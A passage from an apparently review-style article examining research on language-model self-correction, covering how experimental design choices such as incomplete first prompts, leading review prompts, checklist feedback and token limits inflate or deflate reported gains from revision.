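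|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 |

The best split Olausson and colleagues tried between initial programs and repairs put GPT-4 about 8% ahead of fresh sampling in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS, and only with many initial programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%. More initial programs consistently helped, but more repairs of the same program often did not justify the extra compute. The researchers suggest that a varied first batch is more likely to include a nearly correct program.

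They also found that repair often works best on the same problems where a fresh attempt works best. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS problems and 8.6% at competition level, but fresh programs also fail more often on the harder problems. However, GPT-3.5's largest relative gain from repair over fresh sampling, up to 34%, came on competition problems, so the benefit of repair did not simply shrink as difficulty increased.

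The repair rate, f, should be compared with the success rate of fresh second attempts at problems the model has already failed, because the alternative to a repair is another attempt at the same problem. Suppose fresh programs pass 80% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 45%. Most failures come from the harder half, so a fresh attempt after a failure passes only about 23% of the time. A repair rate of 30% would therefore be an improvement, even though it is below the 45% average.

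The figures above count programs, and Olausson and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor repair because it ignores the tokens in the explanations written during repair. When they counted all the tokens that the model wrote, the broad pattern remained. Repair did somewhat worse when they made the model work on one program at a time, as a chatbot user might, especially where fresh programs already passed often. Neither count includes the tokens that the model read, so both leave out the error messages and failed programs that it reads during repair.

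Better explanations made a much larger difference. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for GPT-3.5, the share of successful repairs on APPS rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, and the combination beat fresh GPT-3.5 programs at every budget. But the budget still counted programs, even though GPT-4 is a stronger model and could have written the programs too. In a smaller test, 16 programmers explained the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs, which raised the success rate of GPT-4's repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long the programmers took, so the test cannot show whether the improvement was worth the labour.

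### Revision in sequence against parallel attempts

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) makes the strongest claim for revision. It tested five open models with 3, 6 or 9 steps on three benchmarks, two of them sets of 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model either reread its work and continued or corrected it (sequential), or made separate attempts and chose an answer by vote (parallel). The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. With six steps on the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with the sequential method and 30.0% with the parallel one, a difference of 14 problems.

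The sequential and parallel versions both had a limit of 4,096 tokens per step, which Sharma and Chopra describe as matched compute. This limit may explain much of the gap between them. Each of the six parallel attempts had to finish within 4,096 tokens, while a six-step sequence could spend up to 24,576 tokens on one solution. The prompt for later steps begins "Wait, continue your analysis", so a model that hit the limit could continue its solution in the next step. On problems that need long solutions, the sequential version could therefore score higher without correcting any errors. A fairer baseline would include one uninterrupted attempt with all 24,576 tokens, and parallel attempts with enough tokens to finish.

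In another test, Sharma and Chopra forced Qwen3-30B to use its whole token budget on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Revision led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. This test removes the problem of unused tokens, but the sequence may still have had more room for a single line of reasoning. Some other scores are also unstable. In the main results for GPT-OSS-20B with six steps on the 2025 AIME problems, revision scored 60.0% and voting 46.7%. In a separate comparison of seven ways to combine the answers from those steps, none scored above 50.0%.

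Other work is less favorable to sequential revision. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that none of the sequential methods it cites has been shown to produce better answers than parallel sampling when revision is untrained. A common fault of sequential methods, it reports, is that models fall back on the same answers. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports that longer solutions did not reliably help DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, two models trained to reason at length, and attributes this to their limited ability to revise.

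The comparison by Yang, Li and colleagues used much newer models and far larger allowances, up to 131,072 tokens for a single mathematics answer. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on their 60 mathematics problems, with a stronger model for reference:

| Method | Correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
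| Flash, vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision gained two problems, one of which had an empty first answer. Sampling gained more but cost more, so neither method is clearly ahead at equal cost in these figures. Qwen3-Next, the only other model tested with revision, went from 31 correct answers to 30 with either revision or judging. With 60 problems and one run each, differences this small could easily be luck. The price comparison is more decisive, because Opus solved more problems for less money than voting or judging with Flash at these prices. Flash's price falls by about half at off-peak times, which makes a three-answer vote cheaper than Opus again, though still less accurate.

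### CorrectBench and models trained to correct themselves

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which tests 11 correction methods on reasoning and programming. The paper compares these methods with two baselines that each use one call, an ordinary prompt and chain-of-thought prompting, and describes chain-of-thought as competitive in accuracy and efficiency.

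On GSM8K, one call with a chain-of-thought prompt improves on the ordinary prompt by as much as Self-Refine, a loop of critique and revision. Averaged over the models tested, the ordinary prompt scored 86.5%, chain-of-thought 92.0%, Self-Refine 91.7% and RCI, another such loop, 87.0%. But chain-of-thought scored below the ordinary prompt on five of the seven datasets, including a drop of 12.6 points on HumanEval.

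The largest gains from correction came on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Three models scored below 10% with the ordinary prompt, which suggests that the scoring program missed many of their answers or that the format differed from the usual one. If the program missed answers, some of the apparent corrections may only have put answers into a form it could read.

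Tie and colleagues also recorded tokens and calls on 150 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics:

| Method | Average tokens | Average calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5% |
| RCI | 1,780 | 1.2 | 70.2% |
| RATT (uses outside sources) | 2,185 | 3.0 | 78.7% |

RCI solves about one more problem than chain-of-thought, with output of almost the same length. RATT does much better, but it uses nearly as many tokens as three ordinary answers, and comparing it with one answer cannot show how much of the gain a vote among several answers would match. Tie and colleagues rank efficiency by dividing accuracy by the product of tokens and calls. This does not replace a comparison at a matched budget, because a method that scored 10% with a single 50-token call would rank above everything in the table.

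They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult datasets, where Chain-of-Verification, an intrinsic method, repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. These rates imply a net gain if the model's initial accuracy is below about 84%, but answering again from scratch would have repaired some of the same answers.

Developers can also use supervised or reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) cites examples by Qu and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, both from 2024. Such training may improve first answers as well as revisions, so a fair test would compare the trained model's revisions with votes over fresh answers from the same model, using the same amount of compute.

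CorrectBench includes trained models but makes a weaker comparison. SuperCorrect, built on the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 84.3% on GSM8K, which Tie and colleagues report as a gain of 27.6 points over a base score of 56.8%. They use the same base score for methods built on two Llama 2 models and on Google's Gemma. The reported gain therefore includes the advantage Qwen2.5-Math already had in arithmetic before it was trained to correct its answers.

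## First prompts that leave out part of the task

An experimenter can favour correction by asking for something in the second prompt that the first prompt left out, even after hiding the correct answers and giving both methods the same number of calls. Suppose a shop wants product descriptions that mention the price. The first prompt is "Describe this kettle", and 30 of 100 descriptions include the price. In the second prompt, the shop asks the model to add the price if it is missing, and 95 descriptions then include it. The model has repaired 65 of the 70 descriptions that lacked a price, or 93%, but only by following a new instruction. If the shop had asked for the price at the start, one call per description might have worked just as well.

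A fair test starts from the best possible initial response, so the first attempt needs the same instructions, tools, outside knowledge and training as the correction step. Missing instructions are the easiest to detect, because a reader can compare the prompts and look for requirements that appear only in the later ones.

### Using every word on a list

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models criticise and revise their own output for up to four rounds on seven tasks. In one task, constrained generation, the model received a list of 20 to 30 "concepts", such as *snow*, *cupcake* and *priest*, and wrote a sentence from them. The score was the percentage of concepts the sentence covered. ChatGPT's score rose from 44.0% to 67.0% and GPT-4's from 15.0% to 45.0%. Madaan and colleagues explained that long lists give a model more chances to miss a concept at first, and that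 the rounds of revision let it fix the omissions.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt contained no clear instruction to use all the concepts. It had ten examples, each a list followed by a sentence, and then the new list. The examples they reproduce have only five concepts each. Given one list of 30, the model used 16 of the concepts. The feedback prompt, a question about which concepts were missing, was the first plain sign that the sentence should contain every one. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models tested but had the lowest first score, 15.0%, which also suggests that the first prompt failed to convey the task.

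They reran the task on the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5, with the original first prompt and with a new one that asked for a paragraph including "\*ALL\* of the above concepts". They used the original correction prompts in both cases.

| | First answer (1 call) | After correction (7 calls) | Effect of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first prompt | 53.0% | 61.1% | +8.1 points |
| First prompt asks for all concepts | 81.8% | 75.1% | −6.7 points |
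| Effect of the new prompt | +28.8 points | +14.0 points | |

A paper that reported only the top row would attribute an eight-point gain to self-correction. The first column shows that a better prompt raises the score by more than three times as much without any correction. One call with the new prompt also scores 20.7 points higher than seven calls with the old one.

However, the new prompt changed more than one thing. It dropped the ten examples, and it asked for a paragraph, which has more room for 30 concepts than a sentence does. The 28.8 points therefore measure the combined effect of all the changes. The loss after correction may have a related cause, because the feedback prompt asks what is missing "from the sentence", and a model that condensed its paragraph into a sentence would probably drop some concepts. A cleaner experiment would only add one line to the original prompt. Still,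 the original experiment could have asked for a paragraph at the start.

The rerun also gives a smaller gain than *Self-Refine* reported with the same prompts, 8.1 points instead of 23.0. The most likely reason is a difference in models, since *Self-Refine* came out in March 2023 and must have used an earlier release.

The fall from 81.8% to 75.1% is also awkward because the revisions apparently lost concepts even though it is easy to check whether a word is present. Kamoi and colleagues consider constrained generation unusually well suited to self-correction because this check is easy. (They describe the task as requiring five words, which matches the examples in the prompt but not the test lists.)

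The score also doesn't measure whether the sentence makes sense. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports that Self-Refine often produces longer and longer sentences on this task, each built on the last. In one example, a motorcycle owner "performed a quick tricep kiss on the dance floor's central axis". Self-Refine probably gained some of the extra coverage by making the writing worse.

### Other omissions

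Kamoi and colleagues found worse mismatches in two other Self-Refine tasks. In the dialogue task, where the model had to continue a conversation, the first prompt listed the traits of a good reply but described "Interesting" as not interesting and "Engaging" as not very engaging. The feedback prompt then scored replies on the same traits. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-4's revised replies beat its first replies 74.6% to 25.4%, the largest gain in the main results.

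The other task was to turn a positive review into a very negative one, or the reverse. Some examples in the first prompt moved a review only one step, from "very positive" to "positive" or from "positive" to "neutral". Every example in the revision prompt ended at "very negative", and the sample feedback included an instruction to make the output "extremely vile and negative". GPT-4 scored 3.8% before revision and 36.2% after. A model that imitated the first prompt's examples would have written something too mild, and the revision prompt corrected that.

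On arithmetic, where the question itself states what the answer must satisfy, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of spotting mathematical errors, and report that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Their explanation may be right, since a missing word is easier to spot than a faulty step. But the tasks with large gains also had more missing from their first prompts, and that may have contributed to the difference.

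Giving the model a search engine only for the correction step creates the same imbalance. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of RARR (Gao et al., 2023), which searches the web for evidence only after the model has written its first answer. FLARE, another method in the survey, searches at both stages.

Training can also favour the corrector. Welleck and colleagues (2023) gave their correction models stronger fine-tuning than the models that wrote the first answers. An improvement might then come from the additional training, and training the first model on the same examples might have produced a better first answer. SelFee (Ye and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison fairer by using one fine-tuned model for the answer, the feedback and the revision.

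### Fair and unfair comparisons

Kamoi and colleagues sort experiments by what the correction step could use and whether the first answer had the same advantages:

| Category | What the correction step uses | Example | What a gain can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (fair) | The same model and information as the first answer | Rereading a solution to an arithmetic problem | The model can improve its best answer alone |
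| Fair, with outside information | Information that could not easily have improved the first answer | Running a program the model has written | Outside information can improve its best answer |
| Unfair | Instructions, tools or training that the first answer could have used | RARR's web search | The final output may beat other methods |
| Unrealistic | Correct answers that a user would not have | RCI's reasoning tests | None of these |

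"Unfair" here describes the comparison, so a method called unfair may still be useful. Whether a comparison is fair also depends on how the model works. Some systems can write and run trial programs before they submit a first answer, so an experimenter would have to let them run code both before the first answer and during correction.

Their checklist for new studies follows from these categories. Researchers should name the question they are testing, keep correct answers out of the correction process and report the resources used for any fine-tuning. If they claim that a model improves its best answer, they need a strong first prompt, and they should produce the first answer with the same tools and training as the correction, as far as possible. The checklist also recommends measuring the quality of the feedback, such as how often it detects an error. A separate list for researchers who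 report that self-correction fails requires strong prompts for the correction step.

The phrase "as far as possible" sets no limit, since a critic can always propose a better first prompt. A narrower rule, that the first prompt should include every requirement, criterion and example in the correction prompts, is easier to apply.

Applying these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a model improved its own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. Their survey mainly covers work up to May 2024. They make an exception for tasks that split into easily checked parts, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can verify each name separately.

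### Harmless and unbiased answers

Researchers who try to make models safer are especially likely to run into this confound. They usually want harmless or unbiased answers, and the one-line request for them is easy to leave out of the first prompt.

In constitutional revision, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own reply against a written principle and then rewrites it. Kamoi and colleagues object that the first prompt, both here and in other work on removing toxic text, did not ask the model to avoid harmful content. A less harmful second reply then shows that the model can apply a principle once it has been given one. The revision step might still help, because models can judge whether a reply is inappropriate more reliably than they can find errors in their own reasoning, as Huang and colleagues point out. To measure the effect of revision itself, an experimenter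 would need to put the same principle in the first prompt.

Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, came closer to such a test. They used 2,118 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, that don't give enough information to answer. In one, a Hindu person and a Mormon person are touring a farm, and the question is which of them was looking for an animal to sacrifice. The correct answer is "unknown", but GPT-4o-mini chose the Hindu person.

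The feedback prompt told the model to check that the answer made no presumptions about social stereotypes. The plain first prompt contained no such warning. The researchers also ran a version whose first prompt asked for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes, and they repeated that request at the revision step. These are the scores when the same model wrote the answer, the feedback and up to three revisions:

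| | First answer | After correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 45.4% | 52.7% | +7.3 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to avoid stereotypes | 58.7% | 62.1% | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 77.9% | 90.1% | +12.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked to avoid stereotypes | 86.8% | 92.2% | +5.4 |
| Llama-3-70B, plain prompt | 82.4% | 90.5% | +8.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, asked to avoid stereotypes | 87.3% | 92.1% | +4.8 |

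Adding the request to the first prompt roughly halved the gain from correction. Unlike in constrained generation, some of the gain remained for every model.

The first answers in this table include a short explanation, which lowered the models' scores. When the models received the same request but gave only an answer, GPT-3.5 scored 65.3%, GPT-4o-mini 91.1% and Llama 89.4%. Compared with that single call, correction lowers the score by 3.2 points for GPT-3.5 and raises it by 1.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.7 points for Llama.

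Correction worked better when a separate copy of the model, without access to the earlier conversation, wrote the feedback. In the farm example, GPT-4o-mini gave its own answer full marks within the same conversation, but a separate copy gave it zero. When the prompt included the request, correction with feedback from a separate copy scored 66.9%, 94.2% and 94.8%, ahead of the best single call for all three models. This is fairly good evidence that the review helped.

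The reviewer also received three criteria and three worked examples that the first prompt lacked, so the comparison is still not with the best possible initial response. In one example, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab. The sample answer assumes that the grandfather was uncomfortable with the phone, and the sample feedback marks it down for stereotyping older people. Anantaprayoon and colleagues left examples out of the first prompt to observe what the model could do without them. Adding the criteria and examples to that prompt would show how much the review adds beyond them.

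The correct answer to every test question was "unknown", so anything that made a model more hesitant could raise its score, and a program that always answered "unknown" would have scored 100%. The prompts told the models not to answer "unknown" when they had enough information, but none of the test questions provided enough. BBQ also has questions that do, and running the same loop on those would show whether it lowers accuracy when the answer should be definite.

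### Feedback that reveals the marking scheme

External feedback can also supply missing instructions. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, averaging about ten yes/no questions, that GPT-4.1 uses to mark answers. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item.

In the self-refinement test, models could revise their answers over five turns without feedback. In the guided test, they were told which checklist items they had failed. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 20.8% without feedback and to 98.4% with it. The strict pass rule makes the contrast look larger than it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first answers already satisfied 72.5% of the checklist items, although only 29.5% of those answers passed.

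The guided feedback tells the model both what the marker is looking for and which requirements its answer missed. To help separate the effects of these two kinds of information, one can use a version that Lee and colleagues also ran for two models, which showed the whole checklist after the first answer but not which items the model had failed. Gemini's first answers passed 29.5% of the time, and Llama's passed 4.7% of the time.

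| What the model received after its first answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fifth answer | Llama-3.1-70B, second answer | Llama-3.1-70B, fifth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to refine the answer | 30.7% | 31.3% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist, without marks | 70.7% | 75.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| The items it had failed | 76.4% | 94.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |

After one revision, most of the benefit comes from the checklist. It raises Gemini's pass rate by 40.0 points over a bare request, and identifying the failures adds only 5.7 more. For Llama, the whole checklist did slightly better than the list of failures. Identifying the failures matters more over several rounds, adding about 19 points for Gemini and 21 for Llama by the fifth answer. Some of that later gain may come from matching GPT-4.1's judgments in particular, since GPT-4.1 supplies both the feedback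 and the final score. It agreed with human judges 90% of the time.

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine an answer but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is probably true of many mathematical errors. With an essay, however, a model may be unable to tell from rereading its work that the marker expects a particular point. When Lee and colleagues disclosed half of the checklist items, models fixed those and struggled with the rest. This could be because the models failed to identify the remaining flaws or because they hadn't been told what the marker expected.

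The checklist can also contain more than instructions. For most problems, the researchers had language models write it from the question and a reference answer, then reviewed the results by hand. An item based on the reference answer could give away part of the solution, and the feedback would then resemble an oracle label.

Lee and colleagues showed the checklist only after the first answer. Adding a condition with the checklist in the first prompt could separate the effect of correction from the effect of the checklist. If Gemini passed about 71% of the time in that condition, revising a draft would have contributed nothing to the rise from 29.5% to 70.7%. If it passed much less often, having a draft to compare with the checklist would have helped. For problems whose checklists contain parts of the answer, the experimenter would have to remove those items first so that the model doesn't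 see them before its first answer.

### When a weak first answer is acceptable

Kamoi and colleagues accept a weak first answer when a developer cares only about the final text. For example, Bai and colleagues used constitutional revision, a form of self-correction, to create training data. If the revised replies are good enough to train on, the quality of the first drafts hardly matters.

The final output then has to beat other methods, and the one that needs the least compute is often a single call with the complete instructions. In Huang and colleagues' rerun, that call easily beat the revised output. *Self-Refine* also can't use this defence for its main results, because it compares the revised output there only with the same model's first answers.

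Users sometimes can't give every instruction in the first prompt, though, because many of them discover what they want by seeing a draft that lacks it. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the 159,134 queries they examined in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, asked for some kind of refinement. A test that adds requirements after the first draft is realistic for people who work this way, and a high score shows that the model can accommodate a late request.

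A draft can also lead to information that would be hard to find without it. If a model's biography of a composer gives a date for a concert, a search can check that date, even though the user's question never mentioned the concert. Kamoi and colleagues include such cases among those suited to correction with outside information. An experimenter could let the model search on the question before it answers, then search on the draft's claims during the correction step. Only the improvement over the first answer would count as a gain from correction.

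## Design choices that make self-correction look worse

Experimenters can also unintentionally bias a test against self-correction. A review prompt can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, and a short token limit can cut off its response before it finds a mistake. Some of the best-known negative results came from experiments with weaker correction prompts than Kamoi and colleagues recommend.

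### Prompts that presuppose an error

When Huang and colleagues removed the labels from RCI's loop, GPT-3.5 was told to "find problems with your answer" whether its answer was right or wrong. Its initial answers were right about three quarters of the time on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, so the instruction was misleading for most questions.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) gives an example of how the wording of a self-correction prompt can change the answer. A model was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose "field" from five options. When told to find problems with its answer, it objected that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept "field" when asked instead to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one.

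Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable because they list plausible alternatives, whereas a new arithmetic answer requires a new calculation. Suppose a model gets 76% of five-option questions right, and a leading prompt makes it switch to another option at random 20% of the time, whether its first answer was right or wrong. The damage rate, b, is 20%, but the repair rate, f, is only 5%, because one in four switches from a wrong answer lands on the right one. Accuracy falls from 76% to 62%. The balance point, f/(f + b), is 20%, which is the score expected by chance, so random switching hurts any model that scores above chance.

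Liu and colleagues compared the leading prompt with a neutral one at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model picks the likeliest next token each time. These are some of their results:

| | First answer | After "find problems" | After the neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.9% | 66.3% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.1% | 73.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 77.6% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
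| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 94.5% | 89.5% | 95.0% |
| Mistral-7B, two MMLU subjects | 44.0% | 48.5% | 44.9% |

The leading prompt lowered both OpenAI models' scores on CommonSenseQA by about ten points. On arithmetic, it lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by five points but didn't lower GPT-3.5's. Mistral scored higher with the leading prompt than with the neutral one on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. It had more wrong answers than right ones there, so changing more of them was less risky.

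### Milder prompts and 200 questions

Huang and colleagues had anticipated the objection and tried three milder prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Each cell gives the score after one round and then after two:

| Review prompt, paraphrased | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K (first answer 91.5%) | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA (84.0%) | Llama-2, GSM8K (62.0%) | Llama-2, CommonSenseQA (64.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
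| The answer may be right or wrong; report serious problems | 88.0%, 90.0% | 81.5%, 83.0% | 43.5%, 36.5% | 37.5%, 36.5% |
| Decide whether it is correct; if not, find the problems | 90.0%, 90.0% | 74.5%, 81.0% | 46.5%, 30.5% | 26.0%, 37.0% |
| Verify whether it is correct and explain | 91.0%, 91.0% | 81.5%, 83.5% | 58.0%, 41.5% | 24.0%, 43.0% |

All 24 scores are lower than those for the first answers, so the leading prompt cannot fully explain the drop. Wording still mattered a great deal. Asking Llama-2 to verify its answer cut its first-round loss on GSM8K from 18.5 points to 4, but led to its worst score on CommonSenseQA.

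Each score comes from 200 questions, so one question is worth half a point. GPT-4-Turbo's first-round losses on GSM8K are one, three and seven questions. Whether chance could explain losses of this size depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If m answers changed, and each change was equally likely to go in either direction, the net difference would have a standard deviation of √m questions. With 25 such changes, a net difference of less than about ten questions, or five points, could easily be due to chance.

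Accuracy scores alone don't show how many answers switched between right and wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the example of GPT-4, which fell from 191 to 183 right answers on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' main test. GPT-4 may have changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected none, or changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected all nine that were wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split as lopsided as the first would arise by chance about once in 128 tests, and one as lopsided as the second about once in six. Llama-2's loss of 37 GSM8K questions with the first prompt is too large to be chance, however many answers changed. GPT-4-Turbo's losses on GSM8K may well be noise, although there is no sign of a gain either.

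GPT-4 also had very little room to improve, because 191 of its 200 initial answers were right. Breaking 5% of those would outweigh fixing all nine wrong ones. Reitich points out that to break even, the rate of fixing wrong answers (f) must be 3 times the rate of breaking right ones (b) at an initial accuracy of 75%, and 19 times at 95%. A benchmark that a model has nearly mastered is therefore poorly suited to measuring the benefits of revision, though it can reasonably be used to look for harm.

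### Answers that waver

Some of the scores in the table fall and then partly recover. With the second prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's score on CommonSenseQA fell from 84.0% to 74.5% after one round, then rose to 81.0%. An experimenter who stopped after one round would have reported a loss of 9.5 points instead of 3.

If f and b stayed constant, a score could overshoot the balance point and come back only if f and b added up to more than 1. To go from 64% to 24% to 43% with the third prompt, Llama-2 would have to turn 93% of its right answers wrong and correct 54% of its wrong ones in each round. No constant rates between 0 and 1 can produce GPT-4-Turbo's scores. The rates must have changed in the second round, most likely because the model returned to some answers it had just abandoned.

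Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, studied this wavering in ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models. They found that self-correction unsettles intermediate answers as well as final ones. They attribute failures on simple factual questions to prompt bias and those on complex tasks to errors resembling human cognitive biases. Their two remedies are repeating the question and fine-tuning the model on a few examples. Repeating the question helps, which suggests that the review instruction had weakened the question's influence on the answer. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that the review prompt adds nothing useful about the problem and pulls the model away from its best answer.

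### Neutral wording and zero temperature

Liu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that models have a universal ability to correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. All four of their main models improved on average over six benchmarks. GPT-3.5 rose from 74.84% to 75.93%. These percentages imply about 38 more correct answers out of roughly 3,500. Of these, 16 came from only 100 HotpotQA questions and one came from the 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions.

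The largest gains elsewhere look suspicious. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3B model from the same family scored 85.2% on its first answers. A model nearly five times as large should not do worse at school arithmetic. More likely, many of the 14B model's first answers were incomplete or unreadable, and the revision supplied them in proper form.

The argument about temperature concerns the moment when the model judges its own answer. If it gives one verdict with probability α at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it gives that verdict with probability

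α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)).

A verdict with a 70% chance at T = 1 has an 84% chance at T = 0.5 and becomes certain as T approaches zero. Lower temperatures make verdicts more consistent, but they improve accuracy only if the likelier verdict is correct. In tests on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 did worse as the temperature rose, while GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's tendency to give its verdict before its reasons. Temperature cannot explain the accuracy losses in Huang and colleagues' table of milder prompts, because they ran both models in that table at zero.

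Liu and colleagues also concede that self-correction may work much like other prompting techniques. In one test on CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% without writing out its reasoning and 75.92% after self-correction. It also scored 75.92% with a single call that asked for reasoning.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, changed the prompt to test whether damage to right answers was causing the losses. With the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed about 2% of its right answers to wrong ones per round and lost 6.2 points in all. With a prompt to verify first, its damage rate fell to zero and it gained 0.2 points. A paired test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference (p < 0.0001). Since no damage offset the repairs, a gain that small means the model fixed very few wrong answers. Liu and Meng suspect that a substantial gain requires training.

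### Room to finish the reply

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models had enough space to find their mistakes. Four small open models answered four-option questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Lee challenged every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the model's reply to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens. To get the final answer, Lee then added the start of an answer line and took the option the model rated most probable. This avoids missing answer lines, but it forces a choice even when the reply stops halfway through.

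| | Reply limit | First accuracy | b | f | f/(f + b) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 85.5% | −0.1 |
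| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93.2% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 16.9% | 27.3% | 61.8% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 |

Lee's break-even accuracy is the same as the balance point, f/(f + b). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, the longer limit raised b by about five points but more than tripled f. This moved the break-even accuracy from below the model's starting score to above it, so a small loss became a clear gain. The three Qwen gains at 1,024 tokens are statistically significant. Of the short-reply losses in the table, only Qwen3-8B's is significant, and OLMo's changes could all be due to chance.

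The 96-token limit was tight for Qwen3-4B, whose median reply was 396 tokens when the limit was 1,024. Even a 256-token limit cut short 83% of its replies. At 1,024 tokens, only 6% were cut short. The model damaged 38.7% of the right answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in the replies it finished. Harder questions probably lead to longer replies, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of the cut-off. The comparison between limits avoids that problem because both runs used the same questions.

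Lee also tried to reduce damage by adjusting the models' internal activations. With no room to reason, one adjustment to Qwen3-4B cut damage from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut repairs from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving accuracy unchanged. Lee then trained a classifier on internal states to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. When replies were short, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, but it didn't when replies were long. A test with a short limit therefore seems to measure a general readiness to switch answers, while a longer limit gives the model a chance to tell right answers from wrong ones.

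His design has a bias in the opposite direction, though. The model gives its first answer without writing any reasoning, so it can first work through the question only when it replies to the challenge. A model that could write 1,024 tokens before its first answer might score as well without a challenge. The experiment shows convincingly that short replies hide corrections, but not that answers revised after a challenge are better than carefully reasoned first answers. It also tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters.

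### The earlier answer in the conversation

Most experimenters send the review prompt in the same conversation as the first answer, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the conversation history. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, acknowledges this confound in his own experiment. He gave four recent models weak evidence about the benefits of AI in companies and asked for management advice. Most replies ignored possible confounders, such as other changes the company made at the same time. He then asked each model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". After this prompt, the models revised between 71.4% and 100% of the deficient replies to name a specific problem with the evidence.

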